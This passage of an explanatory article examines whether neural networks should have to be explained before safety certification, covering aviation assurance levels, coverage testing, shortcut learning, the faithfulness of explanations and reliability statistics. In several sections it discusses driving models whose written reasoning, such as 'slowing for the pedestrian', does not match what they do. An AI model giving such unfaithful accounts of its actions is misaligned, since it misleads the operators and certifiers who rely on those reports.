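# Explaining how a neural network reaches its decisions as a condition of safety certification

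## What safety certification asks, and why neural networks fit it badly

In safety certification, an authority decides whether a machine or program is safe enough to use. This authority, the certifier, may be a government agency, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), or an independent organisation that checks products against an industry standard. Certifiers have decades of practice with software that people write line by line. Neural networks, the programs behind most recent artificial intelligence, learn their behaviour from data, and the established methods fit them badly. Some regulators and researchers therefore hold that nobody should certify a network for safety-critical work until someone can explain how it reaches its decisions. How much weight that demand deserves depends on what the established methods give a certifier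 and which part of that is lost with a network.

A safety certificate means that the manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements for a stated use, not that the product cannot fail. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) describes the usual route to certification for electronic systems in Europe. Under the general standard IEC 61508, or its counterpart for cars, ISO 26262, the developer lists the situations that could injure someone, rates the risk of each, and applies extra methods against systematic errors where the risk is highest. An independent body then checks the result against the standard. Two of the 15 experts interviewed for the paper pointed out that the certifier only compares the evidence with the standard, and trusts that the evidence is true of the product.

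A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In some industries the manufacturer writes this argument out. Civil aviation instead relies on DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that leaves the argument implicit. Holloway (2015) set out to reconstruct it in *Explicate ’78*.

### Rigour in proportion to harm

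Aviation certification requires more rigorous evidence the more harm a failure could do. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by their effect and sets an allowed average probability per flight hour for each class. DO-178C then assigns software to one of five assurance levels, A to E, according to the worst failure it could contribute to.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C |
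|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 |
| C | Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | order of 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 |
| D | Minor: physical discomfort | order of 10⁻³ or less (for reference only) | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | no requirement | 0 |

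The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the strictest figure to a goal of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flying hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Software is hard to rate on a scale of this kind because it does not wear out. An error is present from the first flight and causes a failure when particular inputs trigger it. For simple equipment, the FAA notes, engineers can find such errors by exhaustive testing or direct inspection. For complex systems, they may be unable to list all the states, so they cannot test them all, and no test campaign could run long enough to observe a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The applicant may therefore use development assurance, which is planned and systematic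 work to catch errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe a possible failure, the more rigorous this work must be. A software level therefore specifies an amount of work and independent checking, and is not based on a measured failure rate. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require a verifier other than the author, compared with two of the 26 at level D.

### How engineers assure a program that people wrote

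A high-level requirement for a warning system might be that it must sound a horn when an aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is not down. Engineers break this into low-level requirements (read the altimeter, compare the value with 500, read the gear switch, set the horn), and a programmer turns those into source code.

Engineers next establish traceability. They link each requirement forward to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to the requirement that called for it. At level A, the links run through system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code. Code with no requirement above it is extraneous, and Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

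Engineers then test every requirement, with normal inputs and with abnormal ones such as a dead altimeter. A tool records which parts of the code the tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. The weakest of its three forms, statement coverage, requires every statement to run. Decision coverage requires every branching point to go both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which level A adds, requires tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. In the example, one pair of tests would differ only in altitude and another only in the gear, and the horn would change within each pair.

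Coverage analysis is the conventional defence against unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour that no requirement asks for and that may be unsafe. Suppose the programmer left in a branch that silences the horn whenever a maintenance code is active. No requirement mentions the branch, so no test derived from a requirement will trigger it, and the coverage report will show that its lines never ran. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that such gaps can point to functions nobody asked for, or to missing requirements and tests.

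Each step takes something for granted about the program. Writing requirements presupposes that people can state the wanted behaviour in advance. Tracing presupposes that every line has a purpose a reader can recognise, and coverage that different behaviours sit in different branches of the code. One of the experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed named two further assumptions, which concern testing:

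- The uniformity hypothesis: the result of one test holds for a whole class of similar inputs. A test at 400 feet can stand for 399 and 401, because the program does nothing with the altitude except compare it with 500.
- The competent programmer hypothesis: someone who knows the craft does not leave errors that look random, such as those from a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory. The remaining mistakes are of a kind that a tester can anticipate.

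The same expert remarked that developers of conventional software often fail to write these assumptions down. The assumptions are habitual and have worked in practice, but nobody has proved them.

### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network computes its output by repeating one simple operation many times. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

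output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels and the last produces a score for each possible answer, such as "runway" or "no runway". A large network has millions of weights or more, which determine almost everything it does.

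A training algorithm, rather than a developer, sets these weights. In supervised learning, the most common method in proposed aviation uses, developers collect examples labelled with the right answers and divide them into training, validation and test sets. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that follow. The network processes a batch from the training set, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly (the gradient), then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. This repeats over many passes through the training set. Developers use the validation set during training to check whether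 the network has started to memorise its examples, and the test set to give it a final score on examples that played no part in training. For the uses that regulators now consider, developers then freeze the weights.

A trained neural network is opaque in the sense that anyone with access to its file can read every number in it, but none of those numbers explains why the network answers as it does.

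### Where each step fails

An engineer can require a system to recognise runway signs, but cannot write down what a runway sign looks like in every light, at every angle and in every state of repair. The training data supply that part of the specification, so a gap in them is like a missing requirement that reviewers had no chance to notice. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA therefore shifts attention to whether the data are correct, complete and representative. The data should represent the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which its developer claims performance.

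If the data carry part of the specification, one could try to trace requirements to data instead of to code. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed doing this through an intermediate model of the domain that the data must cover. A reviewer whose comments appear with the paper praised the discussion but objected that such a link gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection seems right, because the trace stops at the data and doesn't cover the training that produces the network's behaviour.

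Tracing the weights themselves does not work either. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match automatically tuned values to particular functions of a network, because people generally cannot read the model. A certifier also could not identify extraneous weights, since no weight has a requirement of its own. They avoid this problem at level D by treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because the objectives for such requirements do not apply at that level. On their analysis, a network can then meet every level D objective under the existing standards without anyone explaining how it reaches its decisions. This approach does not work at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) analyses the level C objectives for a sign-reading network and concludes that the same traceability problem makes it "practically infeasible" to identify the requirements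 that the network itself introduces.

Zietsman blames this on non-determinism, which means giving different outputs for the same input. That explanation fits text generators that pick their words partly at random, but it fits a frozen image classifier poorly. Such a classifier in principle repeats the same arithmetic and returns the same answer every time, yet it is still untraceable.

Tests give a certifier some evidence about a network, but less than they give about the horn program. The expert who named the two testing assumptions says both fail for networks. A network's code has no line that reads "compare with 500", so nobody knows which inputs the network treats alike. It may be right about one photograph of a runway and wrong about another that looks the same to a pilot. No programmer wrote the decision rule, so a programmer's competence cannot limit its errors, which may look random.

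Structural coverage fits neural networks worst of all. The code that runs a network is a short set of instructions for multiplying and adding, and every input executes all of it. *DeepXplore*, by Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), found that a single randomly picked input could reach 100% code coverage. It proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. This measure is more discriminating, since a standard collection of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Other researchers then developed finer measures. In 2022, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, by Usman, Sun and colleagues, compared six measures, one of them adapted from MC/DC.

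It is unclear what a certifier should conclude from the percentage of neurons that tests activate. If no test reaches a branch in a program, an engineer can read the branch and find out who wanted it, but a neuron that no test activates offers nothing comparable to read. High coverage is not clearly a sign of good behaviour either. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title, where robustness means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. *Runway Sign Classifier* reports no relevant coverage measure for its network and leaves structural coverage out of scope.

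### Two meanings of "process"

Discussions of certification often concern whether a certifier should examine the process as well as the results, but "process" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In DO-178C, a process is a collection of activities in the software's life cycle, such as planning, reviewing and testing, so evidence about process is a record of how people developed the system. In debates about explanation, the process is the computation by which the finished model turns a particular input into an output.

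The development record for conventional software includes the source code, which people can read to see how the program works. With a neural network, a developer can keep every training image, every label and every setting of the training algorithm, and still be unable to explain how the network gets from pixels to "runway". The developer could print out every multiplication the network performs. Another of the experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues argued that this full calculation is the only true explanation, and that it can be too long for people to understand.

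So a better record of how a network was developed does not meet a demand to explain how it computes its outputs. That does not mean a certifier needs both the record and the explanation, and the conventional approach is less well supported than its long use suggests. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway observe that people often argue, sometimes only implicitly, that software is fit for safety-critical use because it conforms to a standard. They grant that aviation software has a good safety record, yet little is known about whether such standards work.

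EASA's approach to neural networks is learning assurance, a set of planned activities that find and correct errors in a data-driven learning process and show that the model is robust and generalises, meaning that it performs adequately on new data. Most of the evidence concerns development and test results, though EASA also wants applicants to open the "black box" as far as practicable. EASA does not yet consider these measures sufficient for the most critical uses. Some of its harder objectives still lack an agreed way to show compliance, and for now it will accept supervised learning only in components below levels A and B.

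## What counts as an explanation of a network's decision

An applicant who has to explain a network's decision could give the certifier a highlighted image, a sentence in plain English, a rule, or a printout of the arithmetic. People call all of these explanations, but they can contradict each other about the same decision. A certifier who doesn't know which kind they have received cannot tell what it proves.

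*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by imitating people. Its camera images show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as someone presses the brake. The network learns to brake only when the light is on, rather than when there is an obstacle. While a person drives, that rule predicts the person's braking almost perfectly. Once the network drives alone, nobody presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car fails to brake for a pedestrian.

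Such a fault may barely lower a network's agreement with human drivers. Suppose a log of human driving holds 10,000 images. The driver brakes 20 times, for 50 images each time, and a pedestrian is in view on exactly those 1,000 images. The light lags the pedal by one image. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on then agrees with the driver on 9,960 images, or 99.6%. Half of its 40 errors fall just after the driver releases the pedal, and the other half fall on the first image of each braking episode, when braking matters most.

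The car is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. When they added the player's previous action to the input of a network learning the video game Pong, the network predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic game. A network that received the car's recent path scored better on recorded data than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the counts varied widely. A shortcut is a feature, such as the brake light, that predicts the right answer in the data but that the model should not rely on.

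### One decision or all of them

A local explanation covers one output, for example, that the car did not brake at this moment because the light was off. A global explanation covers how the model works in general, for example, that the network brakes when the light is on and at no other time. A local explanation might be enough for an investigator. A certifier decides before any accident, about images no one has yet recorded, and so needs an explanation that holds across the whole operational design domain.

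A collection of local explanations is not a global explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) compares the problem to drawing a curve through points. Many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. If someone builds an explanation by observing the system from outside, the only general way to find errors in the explanation is to keep probing the system. The experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues largely regarded complete, global explanations as unattainable, though some had hopes for newer methods.

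### Convincing or true

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. "Glare hid the pedestrian" is a plausible but false account of the accident. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, not faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise the true account would already understand the model and would not need an explanation.

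Checking whether people work better with the explanations doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

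Checking whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs is more promising, but a false explanation can still pass. In the invented log, the rule "the network brakes for pedestrians" is false, yet it predicts the network's output on 99.6% of the images. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the steps of the explanation match the model's own mechanisms. The pedestrian rule is behaviourally faithful on almost all the images but has no explanatory faithfulness.

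Jacovi and Goldberg don't think perfect faithfulness is possible. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will depart from the model on some input. They would prefer a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs. That seems right for certification, provided the region is reported with the grade. The pedestrian rule, for example, scores 99.6% over the whole log but zero on the 20 images where braking begins. Researchers still lack an agreed measure because they cannot observe the model's reasoning directly. They have to use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

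### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) links to seeing, doing and imagining. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) states his rule that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, however much lower-level data is available. Questions about the braking network have a different answer at each level.

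| Level | Question | Notation | Answer for the braking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How does seeing x change the probability of y? | P(y ∣ x) | On recorded images with a pedestrian, it brakes with probability 0.98 |
| Intervention | What happens to y if someone sets x? | P(y ∣ do(x)) | If engineers paste a pedestrian into a random image, it brakes with probability 0.10, the same as without one |
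| Counterfactual | Given that x′ and y′ happened, would y have happened under x? | P(y_x ∣ x′, y′) | The light was off and it did not brake; with the light on, it would have braked, with probability 1 |

The first answer makes the network look safe. A pedestrian is in view in 1,000 images, the light is on in 980 of them, and the network brakes on those 980. But the hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which switches on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other. Recorded drives cannot show whether the network responds to the pedestrian or to the light, because the two nearly always appear together.

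The symbol do(x) means that someone sets x from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. Pasting a pedestrian into the images doesn't change the dashboard light, which is on in 1,000 of the 10,000 images, so the network brakes on a tenth of them with or without a pedestrian. Engineers can also intervene on the light. De Haan and colleagues point out that switching it by hand would not change what a human driver does, so P(driver brakes ∣ do(light on)) is the driver's usual rate, 0.10. The network brakes with probability 1 under the same intervention, which shows that it uses the light as a shortcut.

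Counterfactuals are hard to test because they concern a particular event that has already happened. In Pearl's example of a drug trial, nobody can go back and withhold the drug from a patient who took it. A frozen network is easier to test. If the car stored its input, an investigator can edit the image from the accident so that the light is on, then run the network again. The result shows what the network would have output. Working out whether the car would have stopped in time also requires a model of the brakes, the road and the pedestrian.

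Things get harder when the claim concerns the network's internal parts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through the case of a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- If certain internal values predict refusal, researchers may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer. They may not say that the layer computes it.
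- If changing those values changes the refusals, they may claim an effect under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that this is the only mechanism, or that it will hold against new kinds of attack.
- If they establish that a certain change would have produced a refusal for one particular prompt, the claim covers that prompt alone.

By the same reasoning, engineers could find a neuron in the braking network that becomes active whenever a pedestrian appears but has no influence on the brakes. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

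The phrase "counterfactual explanation" can also mislead certifiers. In research on explainable AI, it usually means a statement of what change in the input would alter the result, such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan". *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) warns that this is quite distinct from a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. For example, a tool could report that slightly changing a few pixels would have made the car brake. This may be true of the network but of no use in finding out why it missed the pedestrian.

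### The printout and the fluent story

A printout of every multiplication that led to an accident would be faithful and complete. Sheh and Monteath accept that it is, in a sense, an explanation from inside the system, but they consider it too hard to understand and too inefficient to be useful for all but the most trivial problems.

The expert who told Fresz and colleagues that this full calculation is the only true explanation had a background in neuroscience. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, the expert said that people often decide intuitively and work out their reasons afterwards, when someone asks, and that those reasons are not their actual motives. On this view, explanation methods can at best supply a similar after-the-fact justification for a network's decision, one that people can follow.

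Fresz and colleagues reply that an ideal method could summarise the chain of calculations correctly, for example in terms of concepts that people know. The reply is sound for some networks. The summary "It brakes only when the dashboard light is on" leaves out almost every multiplication, but in the invented case it is true of every input, and an engineer can test it by switching the light. Leaving things out helps make the summary useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. The expert's doubt still applies to a network without such regularities, because any summary short enough to read would be wrong too often. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue for the hypothesis that networks contain explanations which people can extract and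 understand.

A justification can be true and still mislead. Suppose a spokesperson says after the accident that sharp braking might have caused a collision from behind. That could be true, and a good reason for not braking, but it played no part in the network's calculation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among the purposes for which people give explanations, along with learning, checking, teaching and assigning blame. An explanation produced after the event isn't necessarily a justification in this sense, since an engineer who finds the brake light a month later has still found the mechanism.

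Newer driving systems write their own accounts. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian", and puts out a planned path for the car. To find out whether the path depends on the sentence, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, intervened on four such models. They left the scene alone and changed the text, for instance from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on because the way is clear. They then measured how far the planned path moved, and subtracted the movement that a harmless paraphrase caused:

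effect of meaning = shift after the altered text − shift after the paraphrase

When Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of a model's written reasoning, its path moved only a little compared with when they blanked out the cameras. This supports their modest conclusion that text and driving are weakly coupled, but it does not show that the text has no effect, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change. Earlier, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, had compared models trained with and without different kinds of information. Removing the written reasoning barely changed how well the models planned, while removing information about the car's own state and its navigation caused large drops. They suspect that the reasoning is a by-product. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing differently trained models cannot settle whether one finished model's path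 depends on its text, which is why they edited the text itself.

Some systems are designed so that the explanation is only weakly linked to the decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce the text and the path from the same visual features but don't use the text to plan the path, because writing out the reasoning first is too slow for real-time driving. Such a model can plan a safe path and give a misleading reason for it.

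A model that correctly answers questions about causes may not plan accordingly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) sorts the visible objects in a street scene into those that affect the car now, those that could begin to, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and those with no plausible influence, such as a parked van. It tested 13 models with questions about these roles. The best model answered 70.6% of them correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on the questions did not correlate with accuracy in planning a path for an altered scene.

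### Who is asking

According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), a system is explainable only with respect to certain aspects and certain groups of people. An applicant who claims that a network is explainable therefore conveys very little without specifying which aspects are explainable and to whom.

A developer wants to repair the fault, and even an unreliable explanation can help a lot with that. If a highlighted image suggests that the network is relying on the dashboard, the developer can cover the dashboard, retrain the network and see whether it drives better. Developers also need what Sheh and Monteath call a model explanation, which covers how the training data led to the behaviour and may suggest where else the same mistake will occur. The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed reported success with explanation methods mostly in finding errors and checking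 whether a model was plausible.

Certifiers are in a weaker position because they cannot retrain the network to test every hint, and they usually assume that the evidence is true of the product. Fresz and colleagues point out that explanation methods make this assumption risky in a new way, because they can produce incorrect evidence even when nobody means to deceive. A certifier therefore needs an explanation that is faithful over a stated range of inputs, and some reason to believe that it is faithful.

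An operator, such as a safety driver, has only a second or two to take in an explanation. For ordinary users of a system such as a service robot, Sheh and Monteath think an explanation they will accept may be better than a true one. That advice would be dangerous in a car. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who trusts a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and suggest that this may be the worst case. A safety driver who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" and keeps their hands off the wheel while the car fails to slow is in much the same position. The driver first needs a timely warning that the car isn't braking and can learn the reason later.

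Accident investigators can also wait for an explanation, because they are studying one event, have its record and may spend months on it. Sheh and Monteath observe that forensic work has the strictest requirements for an explanation's source and perhaps the least strict for its readability.

### Choosing a definition

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of this belongs in the definition of an explanation. One tradition, which Joshi and colleagues trace through work on mechanisms and causation, holds that to explain something is to describe how causes produced it. Another judges an explanation by how well it serves a purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with the first. They define a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the network itself, refers to things that exist in it, describes a causal process step by step, and makes claims that a test could refute. The fluent story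 doesn't meet this definition when its reasons played no part in the output. The printout comes closer to meeting it, because none of the four conditions requires that a particular reader can follow the explanation.

Requirements engineers, who turn what people need from a system into specifications, define an explanation by what it does for its reader. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four of their definitions. Köhl and colleagues require information that makes any representative of a target group understand some aspect of the system in a given context. Chazette requires only that the information contribute to understanding, Bersani and colleagues that it make the matter interpretable to the group, and Schwammberger and colleagues add a goal. The printout meets none of these definitions. None of them explicitly requires the information to be correct,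 so a false account could qualify if its readers feel they have understood.

Leue and colleagues combine the earlier definitions, then revise the result so that an explanation must consist of "provably correct" information and must measurably help its reader. They count information as correct if one can deduce it from proven models of the system and its surroundings. That may suit the smart coffee machine in their running example, which engineers designed from such models. But the only exact model of a trained network is the network's own arithmetic, and deriving a readable statement from that arithmetic is the problem the explanation was supposed to solve.

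For certification, we call a process-level explanation (an account of a network's computation) adequate for a given purpose if it is faithful over a stated range of inputs and a stated reader can use it to answer a stated question. The printout is inadequate because the reader cannot use it this way, and "slowing for the pedestrian" is not faithful if the path does not depend on the pedestrian. "It brakes only when the dashboard light is on" is adequate for a certifier who asks whether the network will stop for people, and that certifier should refuse the certificate because of it.

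## The argument for requiring an explanation, and the case against

A certifier who learns that a network brakes only for the dashboard light has an easy decision. It is harder to decide about a network that has passed every test but that nobody can explain. The argument for refusing it a certificate has five premises:

1. A certifier needs grounds to believe that unacceptable unintended behaviour will not occur.
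2. Behavioural tests alone cannot supply those grounds at the required level.
3. A faithful process-level explanation would supply them.
4. No other evidence would do as well.
5. Developers can obtain such explanations.

If all five premises hold, a certifier should require an explanation. If the first four hold but developers cannot obtain such explanations, the argument supports banning opaque networks from the uses in question, a conclusion with much greater drawbacks. Premises 4 and 5 depend on evidence about other kinds of assurance and about what current explanation methods can do, which later sections report. The other three can be tested largely with arithmetic and a few invented cases.

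### How sure a certifier has to be

Premise 1 is reasonable only if it allows weaker grounds where less harm is possible, as DO-178C does at its lower levels. So the argument is weak at level D, where, according to Dmitriev and colleagues, an unexplained network can already meet every objective. It matters most at level A, where the allowed failure rate is about one per billion flight hours.

That rate is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The system is also likely to be one of many on board that could cause a disaster.

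In practice, certifiers do not always have the grounds that premise 1 calls for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall saying that the aviation software standard of the time required a failure probability too low to prove in practice, so certifiers would accept some other, insufficient method. Some people called this a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini think it more honest to keep a system out of service if it cannot be shown to meet the requirement, to deploy it while admitting that confidence is limited, or to openly set a less strict requirement, at least for its first years. Setting a lower requirement would be a political decision about acceptable risk.

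Refusing a certificate can also lead to deaths if people now do the same job badly. In their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a network goes through n independent trials and has the same unknown probability p of failing each one. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

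(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true probability were higher than 3/n, the network would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing the tests without a failure.

If each hour of operation counts as a trial, showing that the failure rate is within one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The table gives the same calculation for the other aviation levels, treating each level's allowed probability as if it applied to the network alone.

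| Target rate per hour | Aviation level | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Premise 2 is therefore true at levels A and B, doubtful at level C and false at level D, as long as the tests resemble real service. The table also understates the testing needed. Successive hours over the same airport in the same weather are far from independent, so a billion of them provide weaker evidence than the formula implies. A single failure would lengthen the test further.

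In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait on average to see a system fail once. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the level A figure. The average wait was about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and about 114,000 years with ten. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

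Littlewood and Strigini put the same difficulty in terms of belief. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Being 95% sure that it will last the next t hours takes 19 times as many hours of failure-free testing, so a fleet that will fly 100 million hours would need 1.9 billion hours of testing first. Less testing is enough only if an observer has other reasons to trust the program. In one example, the observer wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the program is as likely as not to last a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

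### Ordinary software has the same problem

Both papers are about conventional software, so premise 2 is not specific to neural networks. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Certifiers approve critical software anyway, based on development assurance. A network's developer could fairly object to being held to a standard of proof that no flight computer has met.

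Engineers can read a conventional program and design it to be inspected. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proof and accurate reliability analysis are practical only for systems designed to suit them. A developer who trains a network gives up much of the evidence that inspection, proof and analysis provide, and one argument for requiring an explanation is that it would replace some of that evidence.

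This is a reasonable answer, but Graydon and Holloway's doubt about conventional standards also applies to the lost evidence. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what a system's compliance implies about its reliability. A certifier who asks for an explanation therefore wants it to replace evidence whose value nobody has measured.

### The lower bar on the road

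Showing that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver takes far less testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover that distance in about 12.5 years. Their combined driving time would be 11 million hours, roughly 1/270 of the level A figure.

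Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound, because real cars will have fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Crashes and injuries are more common, so a few million miles can be enough to show that their rates are acceptable. They concluded that test-driving cars before they went on sale could not demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths.

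Cars in service have since driven almost as far as the first of those distances. The robotaxi company Waymo says its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but based them on crash reports that the US government requires. *TechSpot's Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers (2026)* covers an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

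This is strong evidence that a system containing neural networks can drive more safely than humans where it operates. It does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because most of it comes from a commercial service and so was not available when that service began. An overall rate also may not show where the risk is concentrated. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in his post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), says that such concentrations matter too, for example when a technology moves risk from one group of people to another.

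### Shortening the wait

Simulation can speed up testing for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the required level in 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so simulating it this way saves no time. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini note, but it is then uncertain whether the simulator and the method of judging its results can be trusted. For a network that reads camera images, the simulated pictures may lack the details that will cause it to make errors in service.

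Developers could also project a trend from faults they have already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this with failure data from a real program, assuming that its failure rate would keep falling at the same pace. They calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Repairs also cast doubt on the earlier record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be another long run without failures. This is a serious problem for networks, because retraining one to correct a single mistake can change all its weights.

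### Two networks with the same record

Another difficulty, which does not depend only on the number of tests, is that two networks can give the same correct answers for different reasons. Suppose two networks help an air taxi to land by deciding whether the camera shows a landing pad. Network A recognises the circle painted on the pad, while Network B recognises the windsock, because every pad in the training pictures had one next to it. Both answer correctly on all 10,000 test landings.

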